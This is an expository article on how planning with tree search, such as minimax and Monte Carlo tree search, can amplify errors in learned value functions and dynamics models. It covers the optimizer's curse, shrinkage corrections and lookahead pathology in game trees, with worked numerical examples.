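# How tree search and planning amplify errors in learned value functions and dynamics models

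## How search uses a learned evaluator and a learned model

In artificial intelligence, planning means simulating the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. A chess program plays out possible continuations before it moves. A robot controller simulates several sequences of motor commands and executes the start of the best one. Few interesting problems are small enough to simulate to the end, so the planner stops after some number of steps and estimates how good the resulting situations are. Modern systems usually compute this estimate with a neural network trained on past experience, and often run the simulation with a second trained network, but both networks are inaccurate in some situations.

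More search usually gives better decisions. But a planner looks for the future with the highest score, and a future can score highly because it is good or because the score is wrong. Since about 1980, researchers have studied when search reduces the errors in its scores and when it amplifies them.

### States, values and models

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe in its standard form. A state s is a complete description of the situation, such as a chess position together with the side to move. An action a leads to a next state s′ and yields a reward r. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Rewards further off count for less: a reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of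 these discounted rewards, and the optimal value V\*(s) is the highest that any policy can achieve. When each action has a single definite outcome, V\* satisfies the Bellman equation:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V\*(s′) ]

The optimal value of a state, V\*, is the highest available sum of immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next. A system with the exact V\* could play optimally by looking one step ahead and taking the best action, so it would not need to search further. A trained system has only an approximation of V\*, and "value function" below means this approximation, which estimates a state's expected future reward or chance of winning.

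The planner also needs to know which state each action leads to. A chess program can compute this exactly from the rules. A robot has no such rules, so it must rely on a learned dynamics model, also called a world model, which predicts the next state and often the reward. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists navigation, driving, handling objects and operating websites among the current uses of these models.

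### A minimax backup by hand

In a two-player game, the opponent tries to minimize the value. Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The tree then has four leaves, which are the states the search does not expand further. The value function scores each leaf with an estimate of the program's chance of winning. Suppose these scores are 0.7 and 0.4 after move A, and 0.6 and 0.5 after move B.

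The backup is the rule that carries these scores to the root. The opponent chooses the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4 and B is worth min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5. The program takes the larger of the two, plays B, and values its position at 0.5. In a deeper tree, the same rule alternates minimum and maximum over more layers.

The leaf with the highest score, 0.7, does not affect the result, because the opponent would never allow it. The root value is the score of one leaf, copied up the tree, so any error in that score reaches the root in full.

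### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree one simulation at a time and runs most simulations through promising branches, so branches reach different depths. It usually averages scores, whereas minimax takes the best or worst. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) divide a simulation of UCT, the most widely used variant, into selection, evaluation and backup.

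Selection starts at the root and goes down the tree, at each state taking the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √( ln N / n(a) )

Here Q(a) is the average score of the simulations that have gone through action a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the number of visits to the current state, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours actions that have scored well, and the second is a bonus for actions that have been tried few times. DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a variant that scales the bonus by the probability a network assigns to each move.

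Suppose a search with c = 0.5 is in progress in a larger tree than the one above. The root has 10 visits, 6 through move A with an average value of 0.50 and 4 through move B with an average of 0.45. A's total is 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 and B's is 0.45 + 0.38 = 0.83, so the simulation goes through B even though A has the better average. The opponent moves next, and the same rule applies with the values reversed. One of the opponent's replies has no visits yet, so the simulation takes it, because UCT tries unvisited actions first. The state after that reply joins the tree, and the value function evaluates it at 0.70.

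The backup then updates every average on the path. B goes from 0.45 to (4 × 0.45 + 0.70) / 5 = 0.50, and the root goes from 0.48 to 0.50. If the new leaf's score had been 0.3 too high, B's average would have been off by 0.06, and the error would shrink with more visits. Under minimax, the same error would have passed up in full or had no effect, depending on whether that leaf set the minimum. However, B's average includes replies that a sensible opponent would not play, so it approaches the minimax value only as visits concentrate on the strongest replies.

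When the simulations run out, the program has to pick a move. *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that nobody ever properly specified this step for UCT, and some programs take the action with the highest average while others take the one with the most visits.

Shah and colleagues found that the original 2006 proof that UCT converges on the right value was incomplete, and they proved convergence for a version with a bonus that grows faster than the logarithm. Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a chain of ten states where leaving at the first state pays 0.9 and walking to the end pays 1. UCT settles on leaving, and the number of trials it needs to find the better plan is at least on the order of ten nested exponentials.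 Every reward in this example is exact, so a planner can go wrong even without learned errors.

### Value error, decision accuracy and regret

A search can be wrong in several ways. Its estimate of the root's value may be off, it may choose the wrong move, or its chosen move may have high regret, which is the true value lost by taking that move instead of the best one. One of these errors can easily occur without another, even in the four-leaf tree. To see this, let the scores used earlier be the true values, and compare two faulty value functions.

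| Value function | Leaves after A | Leaves after B | Root value | Error in root value | Move | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | B | 0 |
| Every leaf 0.3 too high | 1.0, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.30 | B | 0 |
| One leaf 0.12 too high | 0.7, 0.52 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 | A | 0.10 |

The second value function is badly wrong about the position, but it inflates every option equally, so the choice of move doesn't change. The third gets the root value almost exactly right, but using it loses a tenth of a win. Judging the two by their root values would therefore favor the one that leads to worse play.

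Luštrek, in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, makes the same distinction between "position error" and "move error". Nguyen and Ramanujan run UCT on 500 artificial games and measure decision accuracy, which is how often the search picks a correct move at the root. Unlike regret, decision accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Painter and colleagues use simple regret, which counts only the loss from the action the planner finally recommends. The older notion, cumulative regret, adds up the losses of every trial. UCT's selection rule comes from problems where each trial costs real money, which isn't true of moves in a simulator.

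Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with two actions, the better one still ranks first if the estimate of each action's value is off by less than half the gap between their true values. More accurate estimates would not improve the decision in that state. In the four-leaf tree, the gap between A and B is 0.1, so errors under 0.05 are harmless, but an error of 0.12 in A's value was enough to change the choice. When the gap is tiny, choosing the wrong action loses little value. In Farahmand's test problem, a random walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, regret shrank faster than the error of the value estimates. Over k rounds of computation, the error shrank in proportion to γ^k, while the regret shrank roughly as γ^(1.85k).

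### Why looking ahead normally helps

Suppose the dynamics are exact and the value function is off by at most ε in any state. Look one step ahead. For each action the planner adds an exact reward to γ times an estimate that is off by at most ε, so each action's total is off by at most γε. The maximum of several numbers that are each off by at most γε is itself off by at most γε. Repeat the argument for H steps and the bound at the root is

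error in root value ≤ γ^H ε

With γ = 0.95, ten steps of lookahead cut the largest possible error to 60 per cent of ε, and fifty steps cut it to 8 per cent. The error shrinks because real rewards replace part of the estimate and discounting reduces the rest.

For MCTS with a fixed search depth H and deterministic transitions, Shah and colleagues prove that the error of the expected root value is at most γ^H ε plus a term that shrinks, at best, as the inverse square root of the number of simulations. Running more simulations at the same depth reduces only the second term. The first term comes from the value function's error ε at the leaves, and it shrinks only if the search goes deeper or the value function improves.

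Looking further ahead also lowers the bound on how much reward a planner's decisions can lose. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) shows that, with exact dynamics and a search that finds the best plan, a planner with horizon H loses at most 2γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H) in total reward. At γ = 0.95, that is 38ε for a planner that looks one step ahead and about 3ε for one that looks ten. These are upper bounds, and Farahmand's result suggests that actual losses are often far below them. Another guarantee does not depend on ε. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) restates the known result that if the leaf scores are the exact values of some policy, even a mediocre one, then searching ahead with them yields a policy at least as good in every state.

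### What minimax guarantees without discounting

Board games normally have no discounting (γ = 1), so the shrinking factor disappears and a win on move 80 counts as much as a win on move 20.

If no input to a maximum or minimum changes by more than ε, neither does the output. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) relies on the same property. Applying it at every layer of the search tree shows that the error at the root is no larger than the largest error at a leaf. This bound doesn't change with depth, except that it can tighten when the search reaches finished games, whose scores are exact.

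The guarantee limits the largest error but not the average error. Suppose a value function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, at one leaf in ten, independently. If the opponent is to move and has two replies that both leave the program winning, the minimum is right only if both leaves are right. This happens 81 per cent of the time, so the error rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent. If the program is to move and has two moves that both win, the maximum is wrong only if both leaves are wrong, so the error rate falls to 1 per cent. The worst-case bound holds in both positions but is useless, because mistaking a win for a loss is already the largest possible error.

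Luštrek finds that average error decreases with search depth when neighbouring positions have similar values and increases when wins and losses are distributed at random. In the second case, searching more can lead to worse decisions, which is called lookahead pathology.

### Two ways in for learned error

Errors can enter a planner through the learned values of leaf states and, if the dynamics model is also learned, through its predicted transitions. Transition errors are harder to detect from inside the tree, because the value function may score a leaf perfectly even though the same actions in the real environment would never have led to that state.

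The full bound of Sikchi and colleagues has a term for each:

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ^H) × [ C + ε_p / 2 + γ^H ε_v ]

Here ε_v is the largest error of the value function, and ε_p is the error from search failing to find the best plan, as on Painter's chain. C is the dynamics model's contribution, which grows with the number of steps simulated and is proportional to the model's largest one-step error, measured as the gap between the predicted and real probabilities of the next state. Longer lookahead therefore reduces the effect of value error but increases the effect of model error. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that it helps when the value function is less reliable than the model, which they expect when data are scarce.

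Bounds like this one depend only on the size of the errors. Error size can be a poor guide to the quality of a dynamics model, for the same reason it was for the value functions in the table. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small transition error can reverse the ranking of two actions, and that a model whose predicted next states never overlap with the real ones can still give the exact value of every policy.

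In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) showed experimentally that planning with two models can give very different results even when their total prediction errors are nearly equal. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Six of the twelve numbers describing the state mattered for this task, and the other six tracked distractions such as a randomly moving object. The planner searched four steps ahead and scored leaves with the exact optimal values, so the dynamics model was the only source of error. With a model that had noise only in the distractions, the agent reached the goal in 97 per cent of episodes, as often as with a perfect model. A second model had most of its harmful noise in the positions of the agent and key and the state of the door. Its total prediction error was within 1 per cent of the first model's, but the agent reached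 the goal in only 37 per cent of episodes.

The grid illustrates the point unusually clearly because the experimenters designed the leaf scores to exclude the distractions and knew in advance which numbers mattered. Outside a laboratory, nobody has that knowledge. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate which numbers matter from a learned model and reported a negative result.

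## Why picking the highest estimate favours overestimates

Even when a planner's errors cancel out on average, the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated. This tendency is called selection bias, or the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied it in decision analysis, where analysts might estimate the value of several ways to develop an oil field and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The winner's curse in auctions is similar. If contractors make random errors in estimating the cost of a job, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it.

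### The proof

Suppose n options have fixed true values μ_1, …, μ_n, and each has an unbiased estimate x_i, so that E[x_i] = μ_i. The planner picks the option k with the highest estimate. The selection bias, E[x_k − μ_k], is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. Smith and Winkler call it the expected disappointment.

Now let m be the option that is truly best. Two inequalities always hold:

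x_k ≥ x_m, because k has the highest estimate

μ_k ≤ μ_m, because m has the highest true value

Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option with the highest true value, so x_k ≥ x_m and μ_k ≤ μ_m. If each option's estimation error averages zero, then E[x_k] ≥ E[x_m] = μ_m, so the highest estimate is on average at least as large as the highest true value. The two initial inequalities also give x_k − μ_k ≥ x_m − μ_m. The right-hand side averages zero, so the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its own true value.

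Each estimate x_i is unbiased, but the highest estimate, x_k, is not, because the errors help determine which option is k. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that E[x_k] equals μ_m only if every truly best option gets the highest estimate every time. Otherwise, E[x_k] is greater than μ_m. Q-learning takes such a maximum at every update, so it can train the same bias into the value function.

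The disappointment has two parts:

E[x_k − μ_k] = (E[x_k] − μ_m) + (μ_m − E[μ_k])

The left bracket is excess optimism about the best achievable value, and the right bracket is regret. Only regret reduces the return the planner gets. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but that the decision need not be bad. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is an accurate estimate or low regret.

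### How the bias grows with the size of the tree

In the simplest case, n options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then the largest of n random errors. Each estimate has a 2.3 per cent chance of an error above 2, but with 100 options the chance of at least one such error is 90 per cent.

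Smith and Winkler calculated the expected value of the highest estimate for up to ten options, and Ben-Haim (2019) reprints their table in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists this value for up to 200 options. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give a formula that extends it to 100 million options in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

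| Number of options | Expected winning estimate | True gain | Depth of a tree with 10 actions per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 0 | 6 |

A tree with b actions per state and depth d has b^d leaves. If the planner faces no opponent and collects no rewards on the way, it picks the leaf with the highest score. The expected maximum of n standard normal errors is at most √(2 ln n), which for a tree becomes √(2d ln b). The number of leaves therefore grows exponentially with depth, but the bias grows only roughly as the square root of depth. Discounting reduces this bias by multiplying every leaf error by γ^d. With γ = 0.95, the product γ^d √(2d ln b) rises until d is about 10 and then falls.

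The worst-case bound on root error, γ^H ε, still holds if no state's error is larger than ε, but the typical error may be far smaller. A planner that scores a single leaf will usually get a typical error, whereas one that picks the highest-scoring of a million leaves will get an error near the top of the range.

The bias shrinks when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and the same unit errors. At Δ = 1, the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, down from 0.85 when all three are equal. At Δ = 3, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. These numbers come from their 2007 correction of a simulation error that had made the original disappointments too small. Regret, by contrast, is zero when the options are equal and close to zero when they are far apart, so it peaks in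 between.

### Which errors change the decision

An error that is the same for every option changes no decision, as with the value function that scored every leaf 0.3 too high. Errors that are partly shared reduce the bias from picking the highest estimate but don't remove it. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, two equally good options each get an estimate that is either too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the planner picks it. If the two estimates always err together, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias disappears. For normal errors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the bias of 2.51 for 100 options.

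A network probably makes similar errors on similar states, so leaves that are close together in a tree tend to share errors. Shared errors protect the planner only if they extend to all the options it is comparing. If a tree has ten moves with ten leaves under each, and all the leaves under a move have the same error, the tree contains 10 independent errors instead of 100, and the expected winning estimate falls from 2.51 to 1.54. But the planner still picks the move with the largest positive error, and scoring more leaves under that move would not reveal the error.

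Errors of unequal size do more harm when the planner compares many options, as it does in a wide search. Suppose a familiar option is worth 1 and has an exact estimate, while ten unfamiliar options are worth 0 and have estimates with errors of standard deviation 1. At least one unfamiliar option will score above 1 in 82 per cent of cases, so the planner picks the familiar option only 18 per cent of the time. If the familiar option's estimate were as noisy as the others, the planner would pick it 32 per cent of the time, because it could be overestimated too. With only one unfamiliar option, an exact estimate of the familiar one helps, raising the success rate from 76 to 84 per cent.

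For a learned value function, the unfamiliar options are states unlike its training data. A search often reaches such states because it tries actions that no sensible player would have taken in the training games or episodes. The search's choices therefore shift towards the states least like the training data.

The bias also depends on the shape of the error distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists an upper bound that holds for any shape. If n independent errors all come from one distribution with standard deviation σ, the bias is at most σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1), and some distributions reach this bound. For 100 options it is 7.0σ, nearly three times the bias for normal errors.

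*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses how extreme selection affects true value. Each option's estimate is the sum of its true value and an independent error, and the selector keeps only options whose estimate exceeds a threshold. If the errors have light tails, as normal errors do, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the options kept rises without limit as the threshold rises. Heavy-tailed errors take extreme values much more often. If their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, an enormous estimate almost always comes from an enormous error, and the average true value of the options kept falls back towards the average of all options as the threshold rises.

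Kwa and colleagues were writing about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and about reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The scores of the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But the favourable theorem requires error and true value to be independent, and they note that this is probably not the case in practice.

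A chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so a value function that predicts it does not strictly have a heavy tail, but it can fail in a similar way at the maximum score. If one leaf in 1,000 is a win that correctly scores 1, and another one in 1,000 is a loss that wrongly scores 1, a larger search is more likely to find a leaf that scores 1, but half of the leaves with that score are losses however many the search examines.

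### What minima and averages do to the bias

In a two-player game, the opponent's layers take the minimum, which favours underestimates just as a maximum favours overestimates. Suppose there are ten moves with ten replies each, and all 100 leaves are truly worth 0 but have independent errors with standard deviation 1. If one agent chose at both steps, the root value would be 2.51 too high on average. If the program moves first and the opponent replies, the root value is about 0.71 too low on average, and if the opponent moves first, it is about 0.71 too high. The layer next to the leaves has the most influence because it acts on the raw errors. Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* describes minimax as eliminating both high and low values, because each layer discards all but one of every b nodes, where b is the number of moves per position.

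This makes the root value more accurate, but the program still chooses its own move by taking the highest score. In the example where the opponent replies, the ten moves score −1.54 on average, and the program picks one that scores about 0.83 higher. That move scores higher only because the errors below it in the tree are more favourable.

MCTS reduces the effect of a lucky score by averaging it with others. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom compared averaging with taking the maximum in Crazy Stone, a 9-by-9 Go program that evaluated positions by playing out random games. He used 1,500 positions and compared each method's estimate with the value that a tuned mixture of the two gave after twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the maximum was 37 points too high on average, while the average was 3.3 points too low. Coulom explains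 that with so few simulations, the move with the best value is likely to be just the luckiest one. After 262,144 simulations, the maximum was only 0.25 points too high and the average 0.58 too low. The average had the smaller typical error up to 32,768 simulations, and the maximum did from 65,536 on.

The average is too low because it includes simulations that went through inferior moves. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) proposes a compromise, the power mean, which raises each action's average score to a power p, averages the results weighted by visits, and takes the p-th root. If two actions have equal visits and average scores of 0.6 and 0.4, then p = 1 gives the ordinary average of 0.50, p = 10 gives 0.56, and very large p approaches the maximum of 0.60.

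Crazy Stone's random games gave a new result on each visit to a leaf, so repeated visits reduced the error in that leaf's estimate. A value network returns the same score for the same state each time, so a planner that uses one can dilute the error only by averaging in the scores of other leaves.

Averaging also fails to remove a bias that arises lower in the tree. In the decision trees that Gelman considers, chance determines the situation, and the decision-maker then picks whichever of two options has the higher estimated value. The estimate for the chosen option is biased upward in every situation, so the average over situations is also too high. A planner that takes maxima in a world with random events has the same problem.

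### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically and pull it towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed and independent, the corrected estimate is

m + [ τ² / (τ² + σ_i²) ] × (x_i − m)

Here m is the prior mean (the average true value of options of this kind), τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ_i is the standard deviation of the error in option i's estimate. The noisier the estimate, the closer the result is to m.

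With m = 0 and τ = 1, an estimate of 2.0 with an error size of 2 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 1.0 with an error size of 0.5 shrinks to 0.8, so the second option now ranks higher. If all the error sizes were equal, shrinking would reduce the planner's overestimation without changing the ranking.

The correction removes the bias even for the chosen option. Each corrected estimate is the average true value of an option given all the raw estimates, and the planner chooses using only those estimates, so choosing adds no bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and adds that decisions based on the corrected estimates are, on average, at least as good as those based on the raw ones.

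Both results assume the right prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the necessary distributions would come from. A prior that is too broad shrinks the estimates too little. In an example from Van Hasselt, two options are tried twice each, and each succeeds half the time. The higher observed success rate averages 0.656. A Bayesian estimate of the larger true rate, with a uniform prior, averages 0.658, slightly further from the true rate of 0.5.

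The greater difficulty for a planner is estimating how large the error in each value is likely to be. In a randomized experiment, every estimate comes with a standard error that depends on the number of participants and the spread of their results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that shrinkage reduced bias in evaluations at Meta, even when the data departed substantially from the modelling assumptions. An ordinary value network outputs one number per state and no standard error. It may give 0.7 both to a familiar position and to one unlike anything in its training data, although the formula ought to shrink the unfamiliar one far more. The network's average error on test positions could supply a σ, but using the same σ for every leaf would not change their ranking.

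In *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Tesauro, Rajan and Segal (2012) could tell how large the error at each leaf was likely to be. Each leaf returned 0 or 1 at random with a fixed probability, so the number of trials showed how uncertain its value was. Their search kept a probability distribution for every node and passed these distributions up the tree through the max and min operations. In trees four layers deep with five branches per node, it needed 2,670 trials to bring average regret down to 0.01, while UCT needed 7,330. With a wrong prior on a different set of rewards, it needed 11,720 trials and UCT needed 25,170.

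The leaves in these trees were independent. In Go, the method would also need the correlations between sibling positions, and Tesauro and colleagues knew of no way to estimate them automatically. Crude substitutes, such as using a single correlation for the whole game, gave no advantage over UCT.

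## Game trees in which deeper search gives worse moves

In some game trees, a program that searches deeper chooses worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology. Dana Nau, in a 1979 doctoral thesis, and Donald Beal, in a 1980 analysis of minimax, independently found such trees. Chess programs of the 1970s had played better the further ahead they searched, and programmers had assumed that the same would hold in other games. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, review the research on the pathology, much of which is about why ordinary games show so little of it.

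### A game of splitting a board

The best-known example is a game that Judea Pearl designed to measure the efficiency of search algorithms. Each square of a board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the second player cuts the remaining half horizontally and discards one part, and they alternate until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square holds a 1, and otherwise the other player wins.

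In a long game, the last player can almost always force a win if the chance of a 1 is above 0.382, and almost never if it is below. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, therefore set the chance at 0.382 to give both players a reasonable prospect of winning. His program scored a board by counting its 1s, a sensible evaluator that becomes more accurate as the board shrinks. When one of the two available moves wins and the other loses, the program finds the winning move by comparing the counts one move ahead 61.6 per cent of the time with 13 moves left, and 94.7 per cent with three left.

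Deeper search therefore uses more accurate scores but chooses worse moves. With 13 moves left, decision accuracy falls from 61.6 per cent at depth 1 to 57.0 per cent at depth 9. It rises at depth 10, then drops to 52.1 per cent at depth 11, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. At depth 12 the search is perfect, because each board it scores has only one move left and the number of 1s determines the winner. Nau calculated these figures exactly, then simulated 3,200 games of each length up to 14 moves and got the same results to within 4 per cent. In games of up to about seven moves, deeper search tended to help.

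### Why the choice becomes random

Nau had already proved a more general result for idealized trees in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980). In these trees, every position is a forced win for one side. Whenever the player to move can win, m of the available moves keep the win and n lose it, so a random choice is correct with probability m/(m + n). The evaluator's errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. Under these conditions, as the search gets deeper, the probability that minimax chooses correctly approaches m/(m + n), the same as for random choice. The theorem holds for almost every distribution of errors and for all but finitely many values of m and n, provided the search never reaches the end of the game.

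Deeper search gives worse moves in these trees because it produces more ties. As the search deepens, every move is more likely to receive the same minimax value, and the program then has to pick one at random.

Luštrek's recursion shows how the errors build up. Each position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The chance of misreading a won position as lost is x, and the chance of the reverse is y. Siblings, the positions that follow from the same parent, are independent of each other. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. For the share of won positions to stay the same from level to level, it must be 0.618, since 0.618² = 0.382, which is the share of lost positions.

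Now add one level of search. In a lost position, both children are won for the opponent, and the search reads the parent correctly only if it reads both children correctly. The new chance of misreading a lost position is therefore

y′ = 1 − (1 − x)² = 2x − x²

In a won position, at least one child is lost for the opponent. Both are lost with probability 0.236, and the search then overlooks the win only if it misreads both. Exactly one is lost with probability 0.764, and the search overlooks the win if it misreads that child and reads the other correctly. This gives

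x′ = 0.236y² + 0.764y(1 − x)

Starting from an evaluator that is wrong one time in ten about both kinds of position, the errors develop as follows.

| Levels searched | Won position misread (x) | Lost position misread (y) | Overall error | Wrong choice between a winning and a losing move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.190 | 0.117 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.140 |
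| 4 | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| 6 | 0.275 | 0.221 | 0.254 | 0.248 |
| 10 | 0.480 | 0.253 | 0.393 | 0.366 |

The last column is (x + y)/2, because misreading one of the two moves produces a tie, which a coin toss settles, while misreading both produces the wrong choice. This value approaches one half as the search goes deeper.

Searching one more level makes a win harder to overlook, but it nearly doubles the chance of misreading a loss, and the next level turns those misread losses into overlooked wins. While the errors are small, y′ is about 2x and x′ is about 0.764y, so two levels of search multiply the errors by about 1.53. They grow faster when each position has more moves. With ten moves, the same calculation gives a factor of 3.9 for two levels, so small errors roughly double with every level.

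*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) found the same effect of branching in simulations of board splitting. With six moves left and two options at each, searching four moves ahead instead of one raised accuracy from 80.9 to 83.3 per cent, but with six options at each move, it lowered accuracy from 61.9 to 56.5 per cent. Nau also proved that pathology must appear on any tree with enough moves per position if an evaluator's chance of giving a position its top score depends only to a limited extent on the scores of other positions at the same level.

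### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess programs play better when they search deeper, even though chess has far more than six moves per position and their evaluators make many mistakes. Kaindl, in *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* (1988), cites a tournament that Ken Thompson held between versions of his program BELLE that differed only in search depth. Each extra ply (one move by one player) added about 250 Elo points, a lead at which the stronger player scores about 80 per cent. The eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version by 16½ to 3½.

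Nau suspected that the difference came from how closely the values of sibling positions are related. A chess move changes only a little of the board, so a strong position tends to lead to strong positions, and siblings tend to have similar values. In board splitting, the two halves of a board are independent. To test the idea, he kept the rules and the evaluator but changed how he filled the board. He assigned +1 or −1 at random to each branch of the game tree, and gave a final square a 1 if the values on the branches leading to it added up to more than zero. Squares that shared most of their path therefore tended to match.

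Deeper search no longer gave worse moves. The table gives the percentage of correct choices between a winning and a losing move, from Nau's later results for games with 13 moves left. The middle column shows the product rule, an alternative to minimax that treats scores as probabilities.

| Search depth | Independent squares, minimax | Independent squares, product rule | Similar siblings, minimax |
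|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 91.0 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 93.5 |
| 5 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 94.7 |
| 7 | 58.1 | 62.8 | 96.5 |
| 9 | 57.0 | 63.7 | 98.1 |
| 11 | 52.1 | 67.7 | 98.6 |

Pearl doubted that the values of neighbouring chess positions are so closely related. He wrote in 1983 that it is hard to imagine a position so strong that a really stupid move couldn't spoil it. Kaindl answered that a full search tries stupid moves most of the time, so most positions at its edge are already hopeless for one side, and one more bad move by the other side would not rescue it. Beal provided better evidence by testing the endgame of king and pawn against king, for which a complete table of results exists. He found that wins and losses clustered strongly enough in this endgame to make minimax search beneficial.

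Pearl's own explanation was that real games avoid pathology because they can end early. In the class of games he analysed, an evaluator's error had to fall by more than half with each further level to prevent pathology, and few evaluators could achieve this. But when he let games end at random at every level of the tree, the pathology disappeared, because a deeper search reaches more finished games, whose scores are exact.

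Abramson's *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* gave the first experimental support. Board splitting never ends early, even when the board is obviously decided, as when it has a complete row of 1s. Abramson wrote an evaluator that recognized a few of these patterns and otherwise counted 1s as before. The new evaluator eliminated the pathology in every case where the plain count had shown it. It also gave a large gain where both evaluators behaved normally. When one player searched ten levels of a twelve-level tree and the other looked only one move ahead, the deeper searcher won 66 games out of 100 with the plain count and 90 with the new evaluator.

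Finished games alone can't explain why search helps in chess, though. Kaindl reports that checkmates and stalemates usually made up less than 0.1 per cent of the positions the program MERLIN searched at a world computer championship, and search also helps when it reaches none. Abramson's version of the explanation fits chess better, because it needs only positions whose outcome the evaluator can recognize with certainty. Chess evaluators can't quite do that, but they come close when one side has won a queen.

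A third explanation is that the early models scored positions only as wins or losses and gave the evaluator the same error rate at every depth. Luštrek, Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams instead gave positions real-numbered values and added normally distributed noise of constant size. In their model, each move changes a position's value by a limited amount. If the root is evenly balanced, positions near it are nearly balanced too, and a little noise can make a slight advantage look like a disadvantage. Further down, many positions are clearly won or lost, and the same noise rarely reverses them. Measured in wins and losses, the evaluator therefore becomes more accurate with depth, and this improvement outweighed the growth of error through minimax.

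Minimax can also reduce noise in such a model. Suppose two siblings have true values of 0 and 1, and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1. Their parent takes the maximum, so its true value is 1. When the better sibling is underestimated, the other sibling's estimate is often higher, and using it makes up part of the shortfall. The parent's estimate is 0.20 too high on average because of selection bias, but its root-mean-square error falls from 1.00 to 0.89. If siblings differ by 1 at every level, the chance of choosing the worse move falls from 24 per cent with one level of search to about 21 per cent with two.

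Luštrek simulated thousands of trees in which children's values were spread around their parent's value. Error fell with search depth in nearly every setting, except when he confined values to a range too narrow for children to spread out properly. He then compared the scores of 450,000 positions from the chess program Crafty with those of their successors, and the differences had roughly the bell shape that his model assumed. This supports the model's realism but doesn't establish why deeper search reduces error, since the same data would also fit Nau's account, in which siblings have similar values.

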